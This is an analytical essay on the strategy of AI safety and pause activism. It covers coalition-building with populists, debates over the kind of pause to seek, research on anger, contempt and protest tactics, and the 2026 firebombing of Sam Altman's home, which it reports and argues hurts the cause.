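Alex McCoy, who leads the left-wing side of Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI with or without safety advocates, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. He thinks arguments alone will never outweigh the industry's money, so people who worry about extinction need allies with votes. He told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich technologists is "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people to show up". The London march of February 2026 did draw about 300 people, but PauseAI UK led it with Pull the Plug, whose campaigning starts from present harms.

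McCoy also thinks the complaints have a common cause. He calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a few investors and executives gathering enormous power and answering to nobody. Losing control of a superintelligence would be the extreme case. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants to approach it by "side roads", starting with parents who are uneasy about chatbots or a data centre behind the local school. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also proposes concentrated power as common ground, and urges advocates to visit unions, churches and town halls.

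Possible allies may expect campaigners, in return for their support, to address concerns less abstract than superintelligence. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, Amba Kak, who helps to run the institute, says that AI has to matter to people as something that affects their material lives, "not as this abstract tech thing over there".

Social Change Lab, the group behind the British message trial, has studied whether a movement could bring these causes together. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society's response as small, based mostly in rich countries and split between people working on present harms and people working on extinction. Civic groups working on safety receive less than 0.1 percent of the world's AI funding. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, the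 Lab listed five ingredients of a successful movement, putting grievances first and calling anger "the most obvious ingredient".

Cathy Rogers, one of the report's co-authors, told Transformer that the climate movement can contain very different groups because they agree on one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence share no such goal, and Rogers suggests they meet regularly to look for one. A pause on frontier models might not be that goal, because existing models can already write a script and a pause might therefore do little for screenwriters.

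The evidence that movements change policy is encouraging but not specific to anger. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. They also cite campaigns, from civil rights to gun rights, that put their issues on the political agenda. But without a count of the failures, these successes don't show how likely a new group is to succeed. It is also easy to misattribute a policy change. The Lab's article says that activists rallied around the arrest of Robert Williams and forced cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition. But San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, before Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020.

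Engagious tested more directly whether listeners will follow an argument from more immediate concerns to catastrophe. In dial tests in summer 2026, it found that a message worked with conservative and liberal men and women when it began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face and ended with future catastrophes. But these people heard the whole argument in a focus group, and someone who joins a march against a data centre may never hear the part about catastrophe.

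### Would extinction drop off the agenda?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, thinks that safety advocates would lose control of any mass movement they built. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that the case for catastrophic risk is too complicated to draw large crowds, so organisers would have to recruit people by appealing to fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those recruits would commit to simple demands and treat any change as a betrayal. But safety policy has to change as the technology does. A pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would be unworkable today.

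Leicht adds that a movement against AI risk can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so he expects it to drift towards goals that are more popular and easier to measure. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths, which let them move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose. He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a coalition that could not take up a new cause. That example is less clear than he suggests, because Nigel Farage has since gathered many of the same voters behind Reform UK.

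A test came in March 2026, when US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticised the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective", and reported that Sanders spoke at length about extinction while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. It concluded that people worried about catastrophe were a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

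McCoy could answer that safety advocates are better off as junior partners in a coalition than outside it. Sanders, a well-known senator, was now warning about extinction, and the month before he had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning about it. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, gives safety advocates some credit for this but thinks Sanders's wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, because the issue fits its case against corporations. If so, the wing's politicians could stop talking about extinction once Sanders retires.

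*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to this argument on the forum LessWrong, contends that if an anti-AI movement is coming regardless, advocates should join it and try to steer it. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues much the same. Leicht agreed in the comments that the movement would probably happen, but he doubted that safety advocates could steer it precisely enough and feared that they would only tie their cause to other people's bad policies. But staying out would not protect their cause much either, since extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI in Seismic's research.

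### Would the wrong pause be worse than none?

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that the pause a populist coalition could get through Congress would be more dangerous than no pause. If the United States paused alone, money, chips and researchers would move to other countries, possibly out of any democracy's control. A useful pause would therefore need an enforceable treaty, which would take years, but politicians want a victory before the next election. Groups focused on jobs or the environment have more members than those focused on catastrophe, so they would win most disputes over the details. Congress might restrict what companies release but leave them free to develop more powerful models in private.

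He thinks such coalitions are good at stopping laws but bad at writing them. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a federal ban on state AI laws after opposition from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and others. The ban's opponents did not have to agree on anything else. A pause would require more agreement, because somebody has to write rules about which models it covers, who inspects the companies and when it ends.

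The argument depends on how likely each kind of pause is. Suppose that a movement raises the chance of a pause under a treaty by p and the chance of an American pause alone by q. If the first would do good worth T and the second harm worth N, the movement helps when

pT > qN.

If a treaty would do twice as much good as a purely American pause would do harm (T = 10, N = 5), an angry mass movement helps if it raises the chance of a treaty by more than half as much as it raises the chance of a purely American pause. Leicht thinks a treaty is much less likely than this would require.

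*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* disputes both the harm and the odds. Its author expects the race to end in extinction whoever wins, so even an incomplete pause could be worth having. N would then not be a harm. The author also expects American security officials to resist a pause that did not bind China, and their resistance to push the president to veto it or negotiate. Leicht replied that these officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for years but too weak to kill it, which he finds unlikely.

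The two sides also disagree about what to do instead. Leicht would begin with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then add independent audits, and only later choose targeted laws for the problems the audits find. His critic asks what happens if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can wait for the audits, but the plan will seem absurd to someone who puts it at 50 percent. No study of protest movements could settle that disagreement about risk.

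The pause groups have already written their demands, a treaty and a conditional pause, to avoid the outcome Leicht fears most. But they can't choose which version Congress takes up, and Leicht's warning is most convincing on this point.

Leicht was less prescient about moderates. Radical activists can help moderates by making moderate demands look reasonable, but in March 2026 he saw no moderates who wanted a gentler pause. Centrist Democrats had dismissed the Sanders bill as "idiocy" and "China First". Within six months, more than a thousand people at AI companies, including Amodei, had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. These moderates came from the industry rather than Congress, and the attack on Hugging Face probably influenced them more than any protest did.

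### Does protest spoil the support that already exists?

Leicht thinks politicians take public anger seriously when it looks spontaneous, because a few thousand angry callers may then represent millions of voters. He believes this partly persuaded the 99 senators, and notes that PauseAI had contributed little compared with Bannon. If donors build a movement, its opponents can call all opposition to AI manufactured, including opposition that would have existed anyway.

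Hostile commentators have already claimed that protests against AI risk are manufactured. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, reposted on the conservative site HotAir an attack by Leslie Eastman on the September march in San Francisco. Eastman compared the protesters' warnings to earlier "mass hysteria events" pushed by the left, and took their custom T-shirts and polished message as signs that the march was not grassroots. T-shirts are weak evidence of a hidden donor, and a well-funded march would probably have drawn more than a few dozen people. One hostile article also doesn't show that the accusation changed readers' minds.

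To avoid the charge, Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups can win real protections, but opponents can attack them over their donors too. David Sacks was already blaming "propaganda money" for Americans' dislike of AI when the pause groups could gather only a few dozen people.

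*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, objects to protesting before enough people have heard the case for extinction risk. It argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time. If they first hear about extinction from people they take for cranks, later and better arguments will have less effect. The post does not object to blaming companies, and says the public would easily understand that greedy corporations are risking everyone's lives for power.

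The post explains this with a model in which each person joins a protest only once enough others have joined. Suppose 30 people would march even if nobody else did, another 40 would march if they expected at least 30 others, and another 100 would march if they expected at least 70. The first protest has 30 people, the second 70 and the third 170. If the group of 40 would march only if they expected at least 50 others, every protest would stay at 30.

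An organiser replied that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at roughly 25 to 40, though PauseAI had spread to more places. Other readers argued over whether big protests need small ones first. One recalled German protests against a railway station that had started large, and another answered that the region already had a long tradition of environmental protest. The same sceptic thought a protest that had not grown for many months was unlikely to start growing. San Francisco's march of nearly 200 people in March 2026 counts against that prediction, although the turnout of a few dozen in September suggests that the growth was not a simple chain reaction.

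The critics also worry that a mass movement would damage experts' credibility. Few people follow the debate about AI safety, so Leicht expects the public to judge it by the most embarrassing protester. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would take over an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He cited the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example. An expert who repeats a false claim about water to please an ally gives companies a reason to doubt her claims about superintelligence. This problem is especially serious for an angry movement if anger makes people less careful about arguments.

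Rogers thinks that specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects, and finds some of them "very rude and dismissive". Rules that experts win by working quietly as insiders are also easy to undo without organised voters behind them. Insiders helped to win President Biden's executive order on AI and safety rules in the European Union's AI Act, but Trump cancelled the order, and by late 2025 the Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the Act.

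Leicht would still keep the most delicate policies out of the public eye until at least the next presidential election, to give officials time to work out a compromise. He admits that this delays the public's say, and writes that the democratic objection keeps him up at night. People who are angry that nobody asked them before gambling with their lives are unlikely to accept waiting a few more years to be asked. Leicht also concedes that advocates have good reason to stir up the public if the industry refuses to compromise. The industry figures behind Leading the Future have refused.

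### Is AI becoming a left–right issue?

Felix De Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US wants to avoid a partisan split over AI "at all costs". Anger makes this harder, since many people will see an opponent who has donated to one party as a member of it.

The large petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues found little sign of polarisation in the United States, Germany or Italy, at least in late 2024. Some participants had read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician. The optimistic statement reduced support for political intervention only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand. The pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. The two groups' views therefore moved closer together, and reactions did not differ significantly by country or political ideology.

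The researchers measured polarisation by how many people chose an optimistic or pessimistic petition over a balanced one. Among people willing to sign a petition, the share choosing the balanced one rose by 3.9 percentage points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced statement. It did not change detectably after the pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what campaigners say. This suggests that a pessimistic message about AI need not increase polarisation, but does not show that it would reduce it.

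Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties had avoided the subject because nobody knew who would gain or lose from AI, and so which voters to court. They also found exceptions. Reading a statement made opinion more polarised among people over 65, people who were neither working nor studying, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were most exposed to AI. A populist movement would probably recruit from the last two groups. But these are a few comparisons among many, in a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed.

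A more basic limit of the study is that its politician was invented, and people often learn which side of an issue they are on from real party leaders they already trust. Few leaders had taken a side on AI in 2024, but in September 2026 Eastman linked to an article about Trump calling the AI panic the next climate change hoax. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a supporter of the movement, calls a left–right split close to inevitable and says it would put the cause in "a lot of trouble".

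Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans might find it harder to turn against AI because doing so would upset their alliance with wealthy technologists who fund them. They are also in office while AI spreads, so voters may blame them for its effects. A reader of Transformer concluded that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration. He thought conservatives could be won over by other arguments, such as the horror of living on government payments with no way to improve one's position through work.

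The conservative senator Josh Hawley has expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the Sanders bill, and Humans First has organisers from the far right as well as the left. But an alliance between the two ends of politics can put off moderates, so a bipartisan campaign can still lack a majority. Leicht points out that Sanders and Hawley have also agreed on capping credit card interest, with little result, and that most laws need the votes of moderate senators who don't want to be associated with either man.

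### What does anger do to the companies' employees?

Workers, customers and investors are among the few people with real leverage over an AI company. Protesters ask workers both to object from within and to resign, and these aims can conflict. According to Transformer, safety researchers have persuaded their companies to devote a lot of computing power to making AI controllable, and are quick to criticise companies with weak safeguards. If protesters shame those researchers into leaving, the company keeps racing with fewer people to object. But the researchers do more good by leaving if their main effect is to make the race look respectable.

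Anger could win over some employees and alienate others. Those who accept the blame may feel guilty and try to make amends, while those who think the accusation is unfair will probably be angry with the accuser. In Skurka's experiment on soft drinks, an accusation made opponents of regulation both angrier with the writers and slightly more willing to act, so a message can anger people without failing. But those readers did not work for a soft drink company, and somebody whose salary, friends and sense of purpose come from Anthropic has much more to lose by agreeing.

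The events of 2026 show that many employees share the protesters' fears, but it is unclear whether the protesters persuaded them, because the staff letter followed the attack on Hugging Face as well as a year of hunger strikes and marches. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seems to have had a clearer effect on the protest movement. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI jumped that week, as outsiders find a resignation by someone who has seen the work more convincing than a protest by a stranger.

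Whom the anger targets probably matters more than how loud it is. AI workers joined the July march in San Francisco despite its expletive chants, so rude words about executives do not drive every employee away. But those who came presumably minded the chants least, and attendance cannot show how many others stayed home. Staff can also support the conditional pause without calling their colleagues criminals, whereas Reichstadter's demand that everyone at Anthropic stop work at once offers no such compromise.

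AI lab employees may respond more to evidence than to protest. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* claims that almost all AI researchers who care about the risk have already made up their minds, and that no paper or demonstration will move them. A commenter replied that researchers revise their views all the time and will learn more as the systems they study become more like the dangerous ones. If the commenter is right, an alarming result in her own lab could influence an employee more than a crowd outside, though the crowd might make it easier for her to talk about the result.

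## When does anger turn into violence, and what does violence do to a cause?

Most angry people never attack anyone, so anger alone cannot explain why one person marches past an executive's office while another goes to his house with a petrol bomb. Psychologists have looked for other feelings and beliefs that might explain the difference, especially contempt, the feeling that someone is worthless and will not change.

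### Anger and contempt

In *Beat Them or Ban Them* (2007), Agneta Fischer and Ira Roseman compared how people behave when they feel anger or contempt. Angry people tended to attack the other person at first, usually with words, but reconcile later. Contemptuous people rejected the other person and kept rejecting them. You get angry with a friend who lets you down because you expect better of him. If you despise him, you expect nothing from him, so you have little reason to argue with him or care what happens to him.

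Nicole Tausch and colleagues applied this distinction to politics in *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011). They separated normative action, which follows society's rules, from non-normative action, which breaks them and can include violence. They surveyed 332 students in Germany about tuition fees, 156 Muslims in India about their group's disadvantages and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy. Anger was strongly linked to normative action, but only weakly or not at all to non-normative action. Contempt showed the reverse pattern. People who believed their group could succeed leaned towards normative action, while those who doubted it leaned towards non-normative action.

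Researchers call this last idea the nothing-to-lose hypothesis. Someone who thinks that petitions and marches will never work loses little by abandoning them. But a later study by Morgana Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues suggests otherwise. They studied 419 opponents of same-sex marriage shortly after Australians voted for it in 2017. Those most willing to justify radical action also thought their group was more effective, and they were generally more willing to take conventional action too, so they do not seem to have been acting out of despair. Defeat may push committed activists to try everything, while people who doubt that their group can succeed may give up.

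All of these studies measured what people said in questionnaires, and saying that violence is justified is very different from committing it. A common way to measure "radicalism" is to ask people whether they would stay with an organisation that sometimes resorts to violence, which shows tolerance at most, not support. The order of events is also uncertain. A person who has already decided that violence is acceptable may come to despise his opponents because it makes the decision easier to live with.

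Despite those limits, the distinction between anger and contempt is useful for judging what campaigners say. The request that Sam Altman promise to pause if his rivals do fits anger, because it treats him as someone who could behave better. Chanting expletives at him is closer to contempt. So is describing the whole industry as a malignant conspiracy, as Guido Reichstadter did, because it implies that the people in it would not respond to requests.

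### Does arresting protesters make them more extreme?

Governments can also affect which tactics protesters choose. Recent laws in Britain have made disruptive protest riskier. Davies-Rommetveit, Douch, Tausch and colleagues surveyed 1,375 people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion in Britain for *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026). About a third said the authorities had put them under surveillance, 13 percent had been arrested and 1 percent had been to jail. The researchers asked about lawful actions, such as petitions and permitted marches, and disruptive ones, such as blocking roads or occupying public buildings. They left out violence because they considered it less relevant to climate activists.

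The table shows how strongly each factor is linked to people's intentions, after adjusting for the other factors and past activism. A figure of 0.30 means that when the factor is one standard deviation higher (a measure of the usual spread between people), the intention is 0.30 standard deviations higher.

| Factor | Lawful protest | Disruptive protest |
|---|---|---|
| Anger or outrage at repression | 0.17 | 0.09 |
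| Contempt in response to repression | no detectable link | 0.12 |
| Fear in response to repression | no detectable link | −0.10 |
| Having experienced repression | no detectable link | 0.30 |
| Belief that the movement can achieve its political aims | no detectable link | no detectable link |

The pattern for anger and contempt is similar to the one from 2011, except that here anger was also associated with disruption. The nothing-to-lose hypothesis found little support, because people who doubted that the movement could win were no more willing to block a road. The belief that one's own participation makes a difference did matter for disruption.

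Past experience of repression had by far the strongest link with disruption. Arrest may harden people, and those who had been through it reported less fear. But police also arrest people for blocking roads, and an activist who glued herself to a building last year is likely to say she would do it again. Adjusting for past activism probably removes only part of this problem. Only about one in a hundred of the 160,103 people invited opened the survey, and their median age was 63, so the results may not apply to a movement that recruits students.

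People who merely expected repression tended to be angrier and more contemptuous, which went with more disruption, but also more afraid, which went with less. A government crackdown might therefore frighten off a movement's cautious members while making the rest more defiant. For the AI groups, this is mostly a future risk, because few of their members have ever been arrested.

None of this shows who will turn to violence. A pensioner who sits in a road may have more in common with a marcher than with someone who throws a petrol bomb at night, because she accepts arrest in public and usually takes care that nobody gets hurt.

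### The threat in 2025 and the attack in 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place because a man had threatened to attack staff there, according to *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026). Wired reported at the time that the man had been associated with Stop AI (*OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*). The group said one of its members had assaulted another and renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police. No attack on the offices followed.

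The next incident was much more serious. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that he threw the bomb, then went to the headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured at either place.

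Such a complaint only has to show probable cause, a far lower standard than proof at trial. California charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other offences, and he faces 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges over explosives and an unregistered weapon. On 5 May, he pleaded not guilty to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

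In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf about a late checkout, and they wondered whether anyone had helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is thin evidence of a plot, and nobody had established that she knew of any plan.

After the next hearing, on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which would mean treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified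 a trial. As of July, no court had ruled on what he did or on his state of mind.

Two days after the petrol bomb, police arrested two more people over a gun fired near Altman's property. Nolan wrote that week that it was still unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman, so it should not count as a second attack on the industry without more evidence.

### What is known about the motive?

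Prosecutors rely mainly on a document that the police say they found on Moreno-Gama when they arrested him. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama apparently wrote it, and he seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day. One part discusses the danger of AI under a title that refers to "our impending extinction". Another lists people who run or invest in AI companies, and in it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to call on others to kill, he "must lead by example". The last part is a letter telling Altman that if he survives, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself.

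If he wrote all this, fear of extinction and blame of particular executives were both on his mind. The letter also fits poorly with the theory of contempt, since people do not usually invite someone they consider worthless to redeem himself. But a single document by a man whose lawyers say he was psychotic is a poor test of any theory.

His lawyers and parents point instead to his mental health. According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), his parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems, for which they had been trying to get him treatment. Ward said he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and she attributed his actions to a crisis rather than "any desire to harm". She is paid to defend him, but the prosecutors' account is partisan too. Illness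 and ideas can also work together, since a young man in a crisis may form a delusion out of whatever has been worrying him.

His connection with the movement seems to have been slight. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report. None contained an explicit call to violence, and one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI had reason to play down the connection, but Discord and the FBI could presumably check its count.

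Officials have been careful about calling the attack terrorism. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Newsmax quotes him without the "if". The omission matters to the pause groups because opponents who want to link them with terrorism can now quote a prosecutor.

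### How the movement and others responded

The main campaign groups, including PauseAI and Stop AI, condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Discord banned Moreno-Gama.

Some people on social media approved of the attack. Applauding an attack online is easy, and people often do it for attention or as a joke, so such posts are weak evidence of how many Americans would support violence. But they may encourage someone already considering violence if he takes them as a sign that the public would admire him.

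Altman published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy. SFist reports that he also suggested a critical New Yorker profile of him from earlier that week might have played a role, while conceding that fear and anxiety about AI are justified. Moreno-Gama had checked into his San Francisco hotel by 6 April, the Monday of that week, so he had probably decided to make the trip before he could have read the profile. It might still have influenced what he did once he was there.

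The movement had already faced the question of violent language in 2025, when the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, whom it had hired to work on public engagement. People had circulated remarks he made on his podcast about burning down AI labs. Sherman went on campaigning, and nobody has linked his remarks to either incident. But a spokesman who has to explain that he didn't mean such remarks literally damages the credibility of an organisation that asks governments to take its forecasts seriously.

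### Do warnings of extinction radicalise people?

Nolan reports that some people online blamed the attack on "AI doomers", people who believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Someone who believes a company is about to kill eight billion people could think that hurting one person to stop it is justified. They might even calculate that an act which lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average.

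The calculation assumes that violence would lower the chance of extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, an attack that made a treaty even slightly less likely would be a disaster by the same arithmetic. An attack probably would do harm, because another executive would replace the one who died, the company's rivals would carry on, and politicians considering a pause would not want to seem to be giving in to terror. Most people also think murder is wrong even when a calculation favors it. So believing the warnings does not commit anyone to violence, though a frightened or unwell person may not follow the reasoning this far.

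Research on extremism gives the worry some support. Scott Atran and Jeremy Ginges argue that people are most willing to fight and die for a group when they identify strongly with it and hold a value they would not trade for any material benefit. Few values fit that description better than human survival. But nearly everyone holds that value, and the people who warn most insistently about extinction have overwhelmingly written papers, briefed politicians or marched with a police escort.

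Blaming executives gives a violent person someone to attack, which warnings about an AI race or the probability of catastrophe do not. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama's document named individuals. Altman may be especially exposed because he is the industry's best-known figure. Nolan observes that most people outside the main technology centres who can name an AI company name OpenAI. The risk of violence is the strongest reason for campaigners to worry about the personal accusations that otherwise seem to work best.

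However, technology executives' names are public anyway, and they have spent years publicly warning that AI could cause mass unemployment or human extinction. Nolan regards this as a marketing problem of their own making. If such statements radicalise people, the companies are responsible for some of it.

A third explanation, that people turn to violence when they have no lawful political outlet, does not fit these cases well. Studies of protest offer several versions of it. Clashes with the police can lead protesters who saw themselves as citizens exercising a right to see themselves as opponents of a biased state. People may also stop identifying with the wider society when its authorities ignore their complaints. But Moreno-Gama belonged to the online forum of a group that organises legal protests, and his own lawyer says he had been using peaceful means. The man in the November incident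 came, by Wired's account, from a group that offered its members civil disobedience as well. Both men had lawful outlets, which evidently were not enough for them.

Groups may do more good by noticing members who might become violent than by giving them an outlet for their anger. Stop AI says it went to the police about its own member, and somebody flagged one of Moreno-Gama's messages on the PauseAI server. Nobody has the chance to notice or report an angry man who talks to no one. Still, flagging one ambiguous message out of 34 did not prevent the attack, and volunteers who run a chat server are not trained to recognise psychosis.

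It is unlikely that anyone will settle which explanation is right from the number of attacks. Suppose that violence against AI companies happens twice a year on average, and that angrier campaigning then doubles the rate to four. If attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing four or more in a year when the rate has not changed is

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.14,

or about one year in seven. A bad year would therefore prove little about the campaigning, and neither would a quiet one. Campaigners who say that their rhetoric plays no part in violence can't show it, and neither can the critics who say it does.

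### What do extreme tactics do to public support?

Researchers know more about how the public responds. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about movements that used milder or more extreme tactics. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property. People consistently supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of the experiments they also became less supportive of its cause. Their earlier political views made little difference to these effects.

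Feinberg and his colleagues traced the effect to identification. Observers found the extreme tactics immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the protesters and so identified with them less. This is a serious problem for movements that need to grow, because identification with a movement is one of the better predictors of joining in. The dilemma in the title is that the same tactics attract attention, which a small movement badly needs.

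Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then asked how a radical group affects the rest of its movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone read about the same moderate group, but for some participants, another group in the movement was radical in its demands or its tactics. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence, but radical demands did not have this effect. Compared with a group that used radical tactics, the moderates looked more reasonable, and people identified with them more.

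The two papers are compatible because people in the first judged the movement that had used the tactics, while people in the second judged a different group. A radical group can lose support while a moderate group with the same cause gains some, as long as the public can tell them apart.

Similar evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though it concerns disruption rather than violence. Markus Ostarek, Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Their support for climate policies did not change.

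### Disruption is not violence

The public may treat petrol bombs as different in kind from roadblocks, because a bomb can kill people rather than just annoy them. These studies make it easy to put both on one scale, because the experiments use "extreme" for anything from blocking a highway to violence.

Most of the evidence suggests that violence hurts a cause. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza, in *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd* (2019), used a survey that was already under way in Barcelona when riots broke out in 2016. Support for the 15-M movement, also known as the *Indignados*, was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riots than before them. Omar Wasow found in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that white Americans who lived near non-violent Black-led protests in the 1960s became more likely to vote Democratic, while those near violent ones moved towards the Republicans.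 He thinks peaceful protesters did especially well when the authorities attacked them, because newspapers then wrote about rights instead of disorder.

I doubt the attack on Altman's home helped PauseAI much by making its marches look moderate. Participants in the flank experiments read a clear description of two separate groups, whereas most people who heard of the attack had probably never heard of PauseAI and knew only that a man who feared AI had tried to burn something down. Within a week, Fortune described PauseAI and Stop AI together as "anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack", although one of them forbids its members to break the law.

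The suspect spoke for no organisation that the moderates could be compared with, so it is not useful to treat him as a radical wing of the movement either.

No published poll seems to have measured support for a pause just before and just after the attack, so its effect on public opinion is unknown. Protest turnout did not visibly fall. The San Francisco march in July, three months after the attack, was larger than the one in March by every estimate. But marchers are the movement's firmest supporters, and any damage would be more likely to appear among people who were only starting to listen.

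Violence could also drive away the insiders the movement depends on. An Anthropic researcher who privately wants a pause may sympathise with a crowd outside the office, and even with a hunger striker, but she is less likely to speak up if she has had to shelter in place or thinks a stranger might have her address. Security staff would have good reason to keep protesters further from the doors, and executives would have a respectable excuse not to meet them.

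Campaigners can lower these risks without giving up anger by protesting at offices instead of homes. They can also distinguish their demands from threats by saying plainly, before anyone asks, that they will welcome executives who change course.
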